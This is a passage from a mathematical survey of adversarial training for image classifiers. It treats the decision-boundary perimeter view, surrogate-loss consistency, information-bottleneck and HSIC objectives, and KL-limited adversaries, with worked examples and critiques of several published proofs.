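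There is little direct evidence about which direction works better. Liu and Ojha penalise both, giving one about twice the weight of the other, and report 57.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 10-step attack. A comparable method that penalises the squared distance between outputs scored 1.4 points lower. But their two main terms compare an attacked input with a randomly perturbed one rather than a clean one, and a third term involves the clean output. The gain could come from the change of distance measure, the unequal weights or the extra term. Isolating the effect of direction would require training the same network with KL(p‖p′) and with KL(p′‖p), tuning the coefficient separately for each, and testing both with the same strong attacks.

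## Third view: adversarial training keeps the decision boundary away from the data

Gradient and output penalties measure how far a network's scores move under attack, but the error rate depends only on whether a perturbation moves an input across the decision boundary. In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) study two-class classifiers that output only a label. They prove that, at every perturbation radius, the adversarial training loss exactly equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the data near this boundary.

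### Ordinary error plus a strip of data

A classifier with classes 0 and 1 can be described by the set A of inputs it labels 1, since it labels all other inputs 0. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.

Consider what an attack can do to one example. If the classifier already gets it wrong, the loss is already 1 and can't rise. If the classifier gets it right and every input with the other label is at least ε away, no perturbation smaller than ε succeeds. That leaves the correctly classified examples less than ε from the boundary, whose loss rises from 0 to 1. Writing R for the ordinary error and R_ε for the error under attack, we get

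$$R_\varepsilon(A)=R(A)+P\big(y=0,\;0<\operatorname{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\big)+P\big(y=1,\;0<\operatorname{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\big)$$

up to examples that lie exactly on the boundary. The last two terms are the probability mass in a strip around the boundary. The strip outside A counts only examples of class 0, and the strip inside A only examples of class 1.

This argument uses no derivatives, so it does not lose accuracy as ε grows. It holds for any distance measure, and for finite datasets as well as smooth densities. It also applies to neural networks if we measure classification error rather than cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues split the robust error in the same way when they derived TRADES.

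### A threshold between two overlapping classes

Suppose that 80% of inputs belong to class 0 and follow a normal distribution with mean −1, and 20% belong to class 1 and follow one with mean 1. Both have standard deviation 1. The classifier chooses class 1 above a threshold t. Let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the two densities, each multiplied by the frequency of its class. Under attack, a class-0 input counts as an error if it lies above t − ε, and a class-1 input if it lies below t + ε:

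$$R_\varepsilon(t)=\int_{t-\varepsilon}^{\infty}\rho_0\,dx+\int_{-\infty}^{t+\varepsilon}\rho_1\,dx$$

At the best threshold the derivative is zero, so ρ₀(t − ε) = ρ₁(t + ε). For these densities the solution is

$$t=\frac{\log 4}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\qquad(\varepsilon<1)$$

Without an attack, the best threshold is 0.69. The table compares it with the best threshold at two radii (percentages are rounded).

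| Radius | Threshold | Ordinary error | Strip | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.69 (best without attack) | 11.2% | 4.3% | 15.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.92 (best under attack) | 11.6% | 3.6% | 15.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 (best without attack) | 11.2% | 9.6% | 20.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 (best under attack) | 13.7% | 4.9% | 18.6% |

The threshold moves right because the data are sparser in that direction, so fewer examples fall in the strip. This shift makes the classifier miss more inputs from class 1, the rarer class, even without an attack. It misses 38% of them at the original threshold, 47% at 0.92 and 65% at 1.39. As ε approaches 1, the threshold goes to infinity and the classifier labels everything 0. If the two classes were equally common, adversarial training with any radius below 1 would leave the best threshold at 0.

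Random noise has a weaker effect. Bungert and colleagues show that noise which doesn't depend on the input blurs each class's density. In the example, normal noise with standard deviation 0.5 would move the best threshold only to 0.87. Noise also doesn't strictly produce a penalty, because it can lower the error by moving a misclassified input to the correct side. If an adversary can reject each random shift that doesn't raise the loss, the extra error can't be negative, and it again acts as a penalty on the boundary.

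### From a strip to a perimeter

A thin strip around a curve has an area of roughly its length times its width. Dividing the mass of the strip by ε therefore gives something like a length, weighted by the density of the data:

$$\operatorname{Per}_\varepsilon(A)=\frac1\varepsilon\Big[\rho_0\big(\{x\notin A:\operatorname{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\}\big)+\rho_1\big(\{x\in A:\operatorname{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\}\big)\Big]$$

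Here ρ₀ and ρ₁ of a set are the masses of each class in that set. The error under attack is then R(A) + ε Per_ε(A). Bungert and colleagues call Per_ε a *nonlocal perimeter* because it depends on data up to a distance ε from the boundary. In the threshold example, the boundary is a single point with no length, so the perimeter depends only on the density. At a threshold of 0.69, the perimeter is 0.193 for ε = 0.5 and 0.172 for ε = 0.25, and it approaches the total density there, 0.152, as ε goes to zero.

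Raising the ε in front of the perimeter strengthens the penalty and also changes the penalty itself, because it widens the strip. The coefficient in TRADES sets only the penalty's strength.

In two or more dimensions, the perimeter also favours simple shapes. Suppose some class-1 inputs form a small island surrounded by class 0, and every point on the island is within ε of its edge. If the classifier labels the island 1, an attack succeeds on every input there and on the class-0 inputs in a ring of width ε around it. If it labels the island 0, it gets only the island's inputs wrong. Labelling the island 0 therefore always lowers the error under attack, although it raises the ordinary error.

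Bungert and colleagues prove a general version of this. An operation called opening keeps only the points of A that lie in some ball of radius ε contained in A. Opening A never raises the error under attack, and neither does the corresponding operation on the complement of A. They use this to show that, for Euclidean distance, some optimal classifier always has a boundary without corners, even when the classifier with the lowest ordinary error has an irregular one.

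Other optimal classifiers can still have irregular boundaries. For example, if four data points lie at the corners of a square with side 2ε, and diagonally opposite corners share a label, then infinitely many classifiers give the right label throughout the ball around each point, and all of them have zero error under attack. Any part of the boundary further than ε from all the data adds nothing to the perimeter, so adversarial training does not constrain its shape there.

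### Scores between 0 and 1

The same construction works for a classifier that outputs a number u(x) between 0 and 1, if the loss is |u(x) − y|. One can read u(x) as the probability of answering 1, which makes the loss the probability of a wrong answer. For a class-0 example the adversary looks for the highest score in the ball, and for a class-1 example the lowest. Subtracting the ordinary loss and dividing by ε gives

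$$\operatorname{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\frac1\varepsilon\Big[\int\big(\sup_{B_\varepsilon(x)}u-u(x)\big)\rho_0\,dx+\int\big(u(x)-\inf_{B_\varepsilon(x)}u\big)\rho_1\,dx\Big]$$

where B_ε(x) is the ball of radius ε around x. This is a nonlocal version of the total variation, which measures how much a function rises and falls overall, and which image-processing software penalises to remove noise while keeping sharp edges. For smooth u and small ε, each difference divided by ε approaches the dual norm of u's gradient, so the boundary view and the gradient view meet here.

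The total variation TV_ε(u) is also the average perimeter of the sets where u is at least s, taken over all levels s between 0 and 1. This relation is known as the coarea formula.

The ordinary loss averages over levels in the same way, so the whole adversarial objective for u is the average of the objectives for its level sets. An average can't be lower than the lowest value in it, so no soft classifier has a lower objective than the best hard one. If u is optimal, almost all of its level sets are optimal hard classifiers. The problem over soft classifiers is convex, unlike the search over sets, so we can find an optimal hard classifier by solving the convex problem and cutting the solution at almost any level. Bungert and colleagues therefore call the convex problem an exact convex relaxation.

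### What happens as the radius shrinks

Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, prove that for continuous densities the nonlocal perimeter approaches

$$\operatorname{Per}(A)=\int_{\partial A}(\rho_0+\rho_1)\,dS$$

which is the length of the boundary (its area, in three dimensions) weighted by the density of the data. They establish Gamma-convergence, a kind of convergence designed so that minimisers of the approximate functionals approach minimisers of the limit. Under an additional regularity condition, the classifiers that minimise the error under attack approach, along a subsequence, one that has the lowest possible ordinary error and, among those, the smallest weighted perimeter. At tiny radii, then, adversarial training acts as a tie-breaker.

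The limit is harder to interpret when the densities jump. In one of Bungert and Stinson's examples, class 1 fills the interval from −1 to 0 and class 0 fills the interval from 0 to 1, both with density 1. With the boundary at 0, the perimeter is 2. With the boundary a distance δ > ε from 0, the strip contains only one class and the perimeter is 1. They conclude that adversarial training lowers the loss by shifting the boundary in advance. But by their own figures, the total loss is 2ε with the boundary at 0 and δ + ε with the boundary shifted, which is larger because the shift adds δ of ordinary error and removes only ε from the perimeter term.

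The same difficulty arises in their second example, where all thresholds between −1 and 1 have the same ordinary error, 1/4. The limiting perimeter is smallest at −1, where the density of class 0 jumps. But a direct calculation gives an error under attack of 1/4 + 5ε/16 at that threshold, higher than the 1/4 + 4ε/16 at thresholds more than ε inside the interval. The tie-breaking rule is therefore safest where the densities are continuous.

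A related line of work follows the boundary as it moves. Under mean curvature flow, every point of a surface moves at a speed equal to the curvature there, so bumps flatten and closed curves shrink. Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, obtain a version weighted by the data density ρ = ρ₀ + ρ₁:

$$V=H-\nu\cdot\nabla\log\rho$$

Here V is the speed of the boundary towards the inside of A, H is its mean curvature and ν is the unit vector pointing inwards. The first term shortens the boundary, and the second pushes it towards regions with less data.

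The theorem concerns a modified procedure that starts from the classifier with the lowest ordinary error and repeatedly minimises the perimeter plus a penalty for differing from the previous classifier. The penalty for changing an input's label is proportional to the input's distance from the previous boundary. Without this distance factor, moving a threshold by a small amount s would add a penalty of about |s|ρ/ε and change the perimeter by only sρ′, so for small ε the threshold would not move. The distance factor reduces the penalty to s²ρ/(2ε), and the best move is then s = −ερ′/ρ, which is ε times the speed V in one dimension.

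In the threshold example, V is 0.69 at the starting threshold, and the exact solution t = 0.69/(1 − ε) also initially moves by 0.69 per unit of radius. This agreement depends on the distance between the classes. If their means were −2 and 2, the exact threshold would start at half the speed of the flow, because few inputs would be ambiguous and moving the boundary would increase ordinary error more. Mean curvature flow is therefore a better guide to the direction in which adversarial training pushes the boundary than to how far the boundary moves.

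### The worst perturbation as a random walk

The maximum inside the total variation causes trouble for optimisation. When two perturbations are equally bad, the objective has a kink, and the gradient at one of them can point in a direction that makes the other worse. Bungert and Schmitt address this by rewriting the total variation. They replace the single worst point in each ball with a probability distribution over the ball. A rule that assigns such a distribution to every input is a random walk with steps of at most ε, and for continuous u that vanish at infinity,

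$$\operatorname{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\max_{m^0,m^1}\frac1\varepsilon\Big[\int\big(\mathbb{E}_{m^0_x}u-u(x)\big)\rho_0\,dx+\int\big(u(x)-\mathbb{E}_{m^1_x}u\big)\rho_1\,dx\Big]$$

where m⁰ and m¹ are the random walks for the two classes. The value doesn't change, because an average over the ball can't exceed the maximum and a distribution concentrated at the worst point attains it. But for fixed random walks the expression is linear in u. If several points tie for worst, the maximising distributions include every mixture of them, and these mixtures yield all the subgradients, which replace the gradient at a kink.

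Training thus becomes a problem of minimising over u and maximising over random walks, with a simple formula in each variable. Image denoising has a similar structure and is reliably solved by primal-dual algorithms, which update the two variables in turn. Bungert and Schmitt suggest that the same methods could work here. However, the problem is convex in u itself, and a deep network's output is not a convex function of its weights. Bungert and Schmitt also obtain a similar formula for bounded functions with jumps, which include all hard classifiers, but usually no random walk attains the maximum.

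### From 0-1 loss to cross-entropy

Any adversarial loss can be written as the ordinary loss plus a penalty if the penalty is defined as the difference between the two. For the 0-1 loss, this is informative because the difference is a perimeter. With cross-entropy, as Bungert and colleagues note, the difference resembles the total variation of log u, and the convex problem over soft classifiers may no longer match the one over sets. They say a main reason for restricting their analysis to the 0-1 loss is that such penalties are hard to interpret.

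The penalties differ considerably on individual examples. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.51, the prediction stays right and the perimeter term adds no penalty, but the cross-entropy rises by 0.66. If the attack lowers it from 0.01 to 0.001, the prediction was already wrong, but the cross-entropy still rises by 2.3. Training on cross-entropy therefore also penalises changes in probability that don't affect the error under attack.

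*The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) notes that minimising the error under attack directly is computationally intractable. Training therefore has to use a surrogate, here the worst value of another loss in the ball. A surrogate is *consistent* if driving it to its minimum also drives the error under attack to its minimum. In ordinary learning this property is usually called "calibration", but *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) notes that the term means something different in parts of the adversarial literature.

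Logistic and hinge losses are consistent without an attack but can be inconsistent under one. Suppose that every input's label is a fair coin toss. For a convex loss φ of the margin, the lowest possible surrogate risk is φ(0), and a score of zero everywhere attains it. Another classifier has scores that alternate between +1/n and −1/n so finely that every perturbation ball contains both signs. Its adversarial surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which approaches the minimum as n grows. But an attack succeeds on every input, so its error is 100%, while a constant classifier's is 50%. Without an attack, both have an error of 50%, so the problem doesn't arise.

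According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), Frank and Niles-Weed have characterised which losses are consistent under attack for every data distribution. The 2025 paper addresses how quickly the error falls as the surrogate risk falls, which their result doesn't cover.

A loss that fails when labels are random can still work well on cleaner data. Suggala and colleagues prove that minimising the adversarial logistic loss achieves the lowest possible ordinary error if the probability of each class stays at least a fixed distance from one half and the best classifier's prediction is constant within ε of almost every input. The threshold example violates both conditions because its classes overlap. Clear photographs of different objects may come close to satisfying them when ε is small.

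These theorems also assume that the classifier can be any measurable function. A network with a fixed architecture can't always remove a small island or smooth one corner without moving the boundary elsewhere, because the same weights determine its output at many inputs. The strip formula still gives the network's exact error under attack, but the results about the best boundary's shape may not hold for the best network.

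## Fourth view: adversarial training reduces the information a network uses

The gradient, output and boundary penalties all depend on how the network behaves within a distance ε of each input, whereas mutual information depends on all the inputs at once. The argument for linking the two is that a network that uses few details of its input leaves an attacker few details to manipulate. For a simple class of noisy networks, this idea can be written as an inequality.

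### The bottleneck objective

An information bottleneck network first turns the input X into a representation Z, such as the values in one of its layers, and then predicts the label Y from Z alone. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, train such a network to maximise

$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\,I(X;Z)$$

Without the second term, a copy of the input would be an optimal representation, since no representation carries more information about the label. The second term penalises all the information Z carries about the input, including information about the label. Because Z depends on the label only through the input, I(X;Z) equals I(Z;Y) plus the information Z carries about the input beyond its label. For λ below 1, the objective therefore rewards information about the label and penalises the rest.

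Both terms involve averages over all inputs that are out of reach for a deep network, so Alemi and colleagues replace each with a bound. For the label term they use a decoder q(y|z), which is the part of the network that predicts the label. Up to a constant, the average of log q(y|z) is a lower bound on I(Z;Y). For the input term they compare each input's representation with a fixed reference distribution r(z):

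$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)=I(X;Z)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\;\ge\;I(X;Z)$$

The training loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y|z)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$$

Because of the direction of both bounds, a low loss guarantees a high value of the original objective. The version in *Learning Robust Variational Information Bottleneck with Reference* (Qian, Chen and Huang, 2021) lacks this guarantee because it estimates I(X;Z) with an auxiliary network whose output is a lower bound, and I(X;Z) can be large even when a lower bound on it is small.

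In the experiments of Alemi and colleagues, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each image and draws z from the normal distribution they define, and r is a standard normal distribution. On MNIST, this method lowered the test error from 1.38% to 1.13% at λ = 0.001. The error rose sharply once λ passed about 0.01, because the representation then carried less than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. The error was lowest when the upper bound on I(X;Z) was between about 10 and 100 bits, so the most accurate networks may have kept far more information than the label contains.

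### From a common reference to neighbouring inputs

The bottleneck penalty and the output-divergence penalty have the same form once we apply the latter to the representation:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}_x\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x+\delta)\big)$$

The bottleneck penalty compares each input's representation with a reference common to all inputs, while the adversarial penalty compares it with the representations of the input's neighbours. For example, suppose a representation has one coordinate with noise variance 1, and its mean is −2 throughout the balls around images of one class and 2 throughout those around images of another, equally common class. The adversarial penalty is then zero, and the bottleneck penalty with a standard normal reference is 2 nats. The mutual information is at most log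 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, because the representation's distribution depends only on the class.

The upper bound on I(X;Z) holds for any reference distribution, and the representation of some other input x′ is one such distribution. Averaging over x′, drawn independently of x, gives

$$I(X;Z)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x')\big)$$

This bound links the two penalties. If no two inputs have very different representations, the representation can't carry much information. In the example, half of all pairs come from different classes and have a divergence of 8 nats, so the bound is 4 nats.

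For a Gaussian encoder we can go further. Let z be a function μ(x) of the input plus normal noise of variance σ² in each coordinate, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of μ, its steepest slope anywhere. As with Gaussian regression outputs, the divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ², so

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x')\big)=\frac{\|\mu(x)-\mu(x')\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\le\frac{L^2\|x-x'\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

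The mean squared distance between two independent inputs is 2 tr Cov(X), where tr Cov(X) is the sum of the variances of the input coordinates. Therefore

$$I(X;Z)\;\le\;\frac{L^2\,\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(X)}{\sigma^2}$$

A normal reference distribution centred on the average of μ, with the same noise variance, halves this bound, from 4 nats to 2 in the example.

The adversarial penalty for the same encoder, with Euclidean perturbations, is at most L²ε²/(2σ²). It also depends on the ratio L/σ, which makes this the best case for the information view. If μ is linear, the adversarial penalty equals this upper limit, and combining it with the halved bound gives

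$$I(X;Z)\;\le\;\frac{\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(X)}{\varepsilon^2}\times\text{adversarial penalty}$$

Reducing the penalty therefore caps the information, but the cap is loose at realistic radii. With 3,072 pixel values of variance 0.06 each, tr Cov(X) is 184, and at ε = 0.5 the multiplier is 737. A penalty of 0.01 nats then caps the information at 7.4 nats, while telling ten equally common classes apart takes only 2.3 nats. Any linear encoder that tells them apart must have a penalty of at least 0.003 nats.

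The argument holds for a nonlinear encoder only if the encoder's slope is limited along the whole line between two images. Most of that line passes through blends of the two images that resemble no training image. Adversarial training does not limit the slope there, so the Lipschitz constant is an additional assumption.

### Why a deterministic network needs noise

Terzi and colleagues apply the eigenvalue result from the output view to the representation z instead of the label. At small radii, adversarial training on the divergence between clean and perturbed representations therefore lowers the largest eigenvalue of the input Fisher information. Extending this result to mutual information requires a representation that is random given the input, but most networks are deterministic.

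Suppose, for example, that the input is a single number x from a normal distribution with variance 1, and let z = ax. For any nonzero a, dividing z by a recovers x to infinitely many decimal places, so the mutual information between x and z is infinite. This holds at both a = 1 and a = 0.01, although the second slope is a hundred times smaller. A smaller slope reduces the information only when there is noise. If z = ax plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1, the mutual information is ½ log(1 + 100a²), which is 2.31 nats at a = 1 and 0.005 nats at a = 0.01.

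The same difficulty arises with real networks. Terzi and colleagues point out that one can approximately reconstruct images from the features of adversarially trained networks, which seems to contradict the claim that these networks discard information. Their answer uses *effective information*, a notion from earlier work by Achille and Soatto. It counts only the information that survives when one adds noise to the weights.

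The noise comes from a trade-off. Let the weights follow a normal distribution Q centred on their trained values, let P be a broad normal distribution with variance v, and choose Q's covariance Σ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\big[L(w)\big]+c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

The divergence, which Terzi and colleagues call the information in the weights, is large when Q specifies the weights precisely, and c is its price. Expanding the loss to second order gives

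$$\Sigma=c\,\Big(H+\frac{c}{v}I\Big)^{-1}$$

where H holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Weights that matter to the loss get little noise and the others get a lot. At c = 0.01 and v = 1, a weight with second derivative 100 gets noise with standard deviation 0.01, and one with second derivative 0.01 gets 0.71. The effective information is the mutual information between the input and the representation that these noisy weights produce. A detail that reaches the representation only through weights the classifier doesn't need is mostly lost in the noise. Terzi and colleagues justify the choice by the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which perturbs the weights during training.

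### The log-determinant approximation

Let F be the input Fisher information of the noisy representation, |F| its determinant and n the number of inputs. The approximation that Terzi and colleagues use is

$$I_{\text{eff}}\approx H(X)-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\tfrac12\log\frac{(2\pi e)^n}{|F|}\Big]$$

Here H(X) is the entropy of the input. The bracket is the entropy of a normal distribution with covariance F⁻¹, which represents the uncertainty about x that remains after seeing the noisy representation. A smaller determinant of F means more remaining uncertainty, and so less information. The formula assumes that the weight noise is small and that the inputs compatible with a given z cluster around a single most likely input.

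The one-dimensional example shows how much depends on these conditions. Its Fisher information is a²/0.01.

| Slope a | Fisher information | Exact information (nats) | Approximation (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −2.30 |

The approximation is very accurate while the representation carries plenty of information, but it fails once the noise is as large as the signal. The last row is meaningless because mutual information can't be negative. The formula is therefore unreliable under strong compression, which is where we would want to use it. Another problem is that the determinant is zero if the representation ignores some direction in input space, as it must when it has fewer coordinates than the input.

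Lowering the largest eigenvalue also doesn't necessarily lower the determinant, which is the product of all the eigenvalues. If adversarial training changed a pair of eigenvalues from (100, 1) to (10, 10), the largest would fall tenfold but the determinant would stay at 100. Terzi and colleagues say that increasing ε lowers the determinant, but they don't prove it. Because no eigenvalue exceeds the largest one, λ₁, log |F| is at most n log λ₁, so a sufficiently low λ₁ does force the determinant down. With thousands of inputs, though, log |F| may be far below this bound both before and after training.

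F can fall because the representation responds less steeply to the input, or because the loss becomes less sensitive to the weights, which then get more noise. Terzi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several radii and found that this noise grew with the radius. They take this as evidence that a network can become robust without smaller input slopes. But weight noise can grow while the slopes shrink, and Roth and colleagues found that adversarial training shrank the Jacobian's singular values, so both changes may well occur together.

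### The Hilbert-Schmidt bottleneck

One can also avoid the infinities by measuring dependence in another way. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses kernels, functions k(x, x′) that are near 1 for similar inputs and near 0 for dissimilar ones. It measures whether pairs of examples with similar inputs also tend to have similar representations:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\mathbb{E}_{x'}k(x,x')\;\mathbb{E}_{z'}k(z,z')\big]$$

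For example, let X be a fair coin toss and let the kernel be 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise. If Z copies X, the three terms give ½ + ¼ − ½ = ¼. If Z is an independent toss, they give ¼ + ¼ − ½ = 0.

With a smooth kernel, HSIC stays finite for a deterministic network and falls when the slopes shrink. For example, dividing z by 1,000 makes a kernel of fixed width give nearly the same value for every pair of representations, so HSIC drops almost to zero even though z still determines x. The kernel's width sets the scale for HSIC, as noise did for mutual information.

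Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, add this measure to the ordinary loss for every layer Z_j:

$$\mathbb{E}[L]+\sum_j\Big[\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_j)-\lambda'\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z_j)\Big]$$

The label term is essential. Removing it on CIFAR-10 made the representation independent of the input and reduced accuracy to 10%, which is no better than guessing.

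Their main theorem concerns a network with one output h, normally distributed inputs with variance σ² in each of d coordinates, and maximum-norm perturbations of radius ε:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|h(X+\delta)-h(X)|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\,C\,d}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)+o(\varepsilon)$$

The factor C depends on how large the functions in the kernel's class can be, and it grows slowly as ε shrinks. The last term becomes negligible relative to ε at small radii.

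The proof has three steps. First, HSIC limits the covariance between any bounded function of the input and any bounded function of the representation, so it limits the covariance between each (truncated) input coordinate and the output. Second, for normal inputs, this covariance equals σ² times the average slope of the output in that coordinate, by Stein's identity. Third, adding up the resulting limits on the slopes over all coordinates gives a limit on the first-order change in the output.

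The proof appears to make a mistake when it moves from slopes to output changes. The covariance argument limits the *average slope*, in which positive and negative slopes cancel, but the final step uses the average *absolute* slope. For h(x) = sin 5x and a standard normal input, the average slope is about 0.00002, while the average absolute slope is 3.2. The printed proof supports a limit on how far the average output moves when every input shifts by the same δ, but an attacker who chooses δ separately for each input can do much more damage. The theorem might still be provable another way, but as it stands it gives little assurance against adversarial examples.

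### Maximising information under attack

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, want the representation to carry *more* information. They let an adversary replace the input X with X′ by moving each input at most ε, and they maximise the information that remains in the worst case:

$$I_{\text{worst}}(g)=\min_{X'}\,I\big(X';g(X')\big)$$

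Here g is the function that computes the representation. They call the drop from I(X;g(X)) to this minimum the *representation vulnerability*.

Their reason is a lower bound on the error rate under attack. For N equally common classes, every classifier that uses g has

$$\text{error under attack}\;\ge\;1-\frac{I_{\text{worst}}(g)+\log 2}{\log N}$$

This follows from Fano's inequality, under which nobody can reliably guess a label from a variable that carries little information about it. Under attack, the representation can't carry more information about the label than about X′. With ten classes and a worst-case information of 1 nat, at least 26% of inputs are vulnerable. The bound is zero or negative, and therefore uninformative, from 1.61 nats upwards with ten classes and at any value with two. High worst-case information is therefore necessary for robustness when there are many classes,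 but the bound doesn't show that it is sufficient.

For a one-bit representation, the vulnerability depends on the data near the decision boundary, as in the boundary view. Suppose the bit takes each value on half of the inputs, and 10% of all inputs lie within ε of the boundary on each side. The adversary lowers the information most by moving the nearby inputs on one side across the boundary. The bit then takes its two values with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the information falls only from 0.693 to 0.673 nats, even though an attack can flip the bit on 20% of inputs. If the adversary moved both groups across, the information wouldn't fall at all, because the definition uses the perturbed input rather than the original one.

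Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a mixture of two normal distributions, the vulnerability of such a bit rises with the extra error that attacks cause. (The upper and lower limits in their printed theorem are swapped.) The objective needs no labels, so one can learn the representation before choosing a task.

The information objectives therefore differ in sign as well as in the variables they relate.

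| Approach | Dependence it measures | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variational bottleneck | Clean input and noisy representation | Down |
| Hilbert-Schmidt bottleneck | Clean input and every layer | Down |
| Effective information | Clean input and representation under weight noise | Down, as a claimed result of adversarial training |
| Information in the weights | Weights and training data | Down, as a claimed result of adversarial training |
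| Worst-case information | Perturbed input and its representation | Up |

A representation needs log N nats to carry the label and preserve it under attack. Below that level, both the bottlenecks and Zhu and colleagues' worst-case objective can favour more information. Above it, the bottlenecks penalise extra detail, such as the background of a photograph, while the worst-case objective rewards any detail that survives the attack. The claim that adversarial training reduces information therefore applies at best to the details an attacker can exploit.

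### A KL budget for the adversary

The KL divergence has another use in this literature, which has nothing to do with what the network's representation reveals. Here it limits the adversary. Let P be a distribution of random perturbations, such as uniform noise in the ball, and let ℓ be the loss on the perturbed input. The adversary may replace P with any other distribution Q but pays 1/β for each nat of divergence from P. The resulting loss has a closed form:

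$$\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\beta\ell}\big]$$

This result follows from the Donsker-Varadhan formula, which Qian and colleagues use to estimate mutual information. For any function T, the formula gives KL(Q‖P) ≥ E_Q[T] − log E_P[e^T]. Setting T = βℓ and rearranging gives βE_Q[ℓ] − KL(Q‖P) ≤ log E_P[e^{βℓ}] for every Q. The adversary reaches this bound by multiplying each perturbation's probability under P by a factor proportional to e^{βℓ}.

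As β goes to zero, the penalty for departing from P grows without limit, and the loss becomes the average under random noise. As β goes to infinity, the penalty vanishes and the loss approaches the maximum over all the perturbations P allows, which is adversarial training if P covers the ball. For example, if 1% of random perturbations give a loss of 5 and the rest give 0.1, the loss rises from about 0.15 towards 5 as β increases.

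| β | Adversary's probability of the harmful 1% | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 0.16 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.95 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 4.54 |
| ∞ | 100% | 5 |

Choosing only perturbations from a set that has probability s under P incurs a penalty of log(1/s) nats. In high dimensions the harmful set can be extremely improbable, so β has to be very large before the adversary comes close to the worst case. For example, if the loss is linear in 3,072 pixels with equal slopes, and the worst maximum-norm perturbation raises it by 1, then with uniform noise as P the adversary achieves half of that increase only at β ≈ 13,000.

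If P is normal noise with variance η² and the loss is linear with gradient g, the formula gives an increase of βη²‖g‖²/2. This is the same squared gradient penalty as for the adversary penalised for squared distance, with τ = βη². The two adversaries coincide here because the KL divergence between a normal distribution and the same distribution shifted by δ is exactly ‖δ‖²/(2η²) nats.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) build a training method on this family in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. They aim to increase *probabilistic robustness*, the probability that the classifier is right under random perturbations from P. A misclassified input has a cross-entropy of at least log 2 (about 0.69), so if the average loss under P is 0.1, at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of perturbations cause an error. They use the same reasoning to derive a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, and prove that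 the bound still holds when the KL-limited loss replaces the average.

The method is presented as a scaled form of adversarial training. However, the KL-limited loss provably rises with β, so the bound is tightest at β = 0, where the method reduces to plain noise averaging. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer the adversary to random noise.

The experiments show a trade-off. The table gives accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the random perturbations at the largest scale tested.

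| Training method | Clean | Random perturbations | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75 | 16.36 | 0.00 |
| PGD adversarial training | 82.00 | 77.03 | 45.80 |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.44 | 80.62 | 32.53 |

The new method gains 3.6 points under random perturbations and loses 13.3 under PGD, as one might expect from an adversary between noise and the worst case. However, the experiments probably do not test the middle of that range. Nominally, β is about 0.42, and P is a normal distribution wide enough to cover most of the range of pixel values. But the algorithm searches for perturbations by gradient steps of size 0.3 with added noise of only 0.001 per pixel. By the standard formula for such samplers, this multiplies the exponent of the target distribution by about 600,000, which makes the search nearly deterministic. In practice, it therefore resembles the adversary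 penalised for squared distance more than it resembles a mild reweighting of random noise.

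## Does the gradient penalty match adversarial training at practical perturbation sizes?

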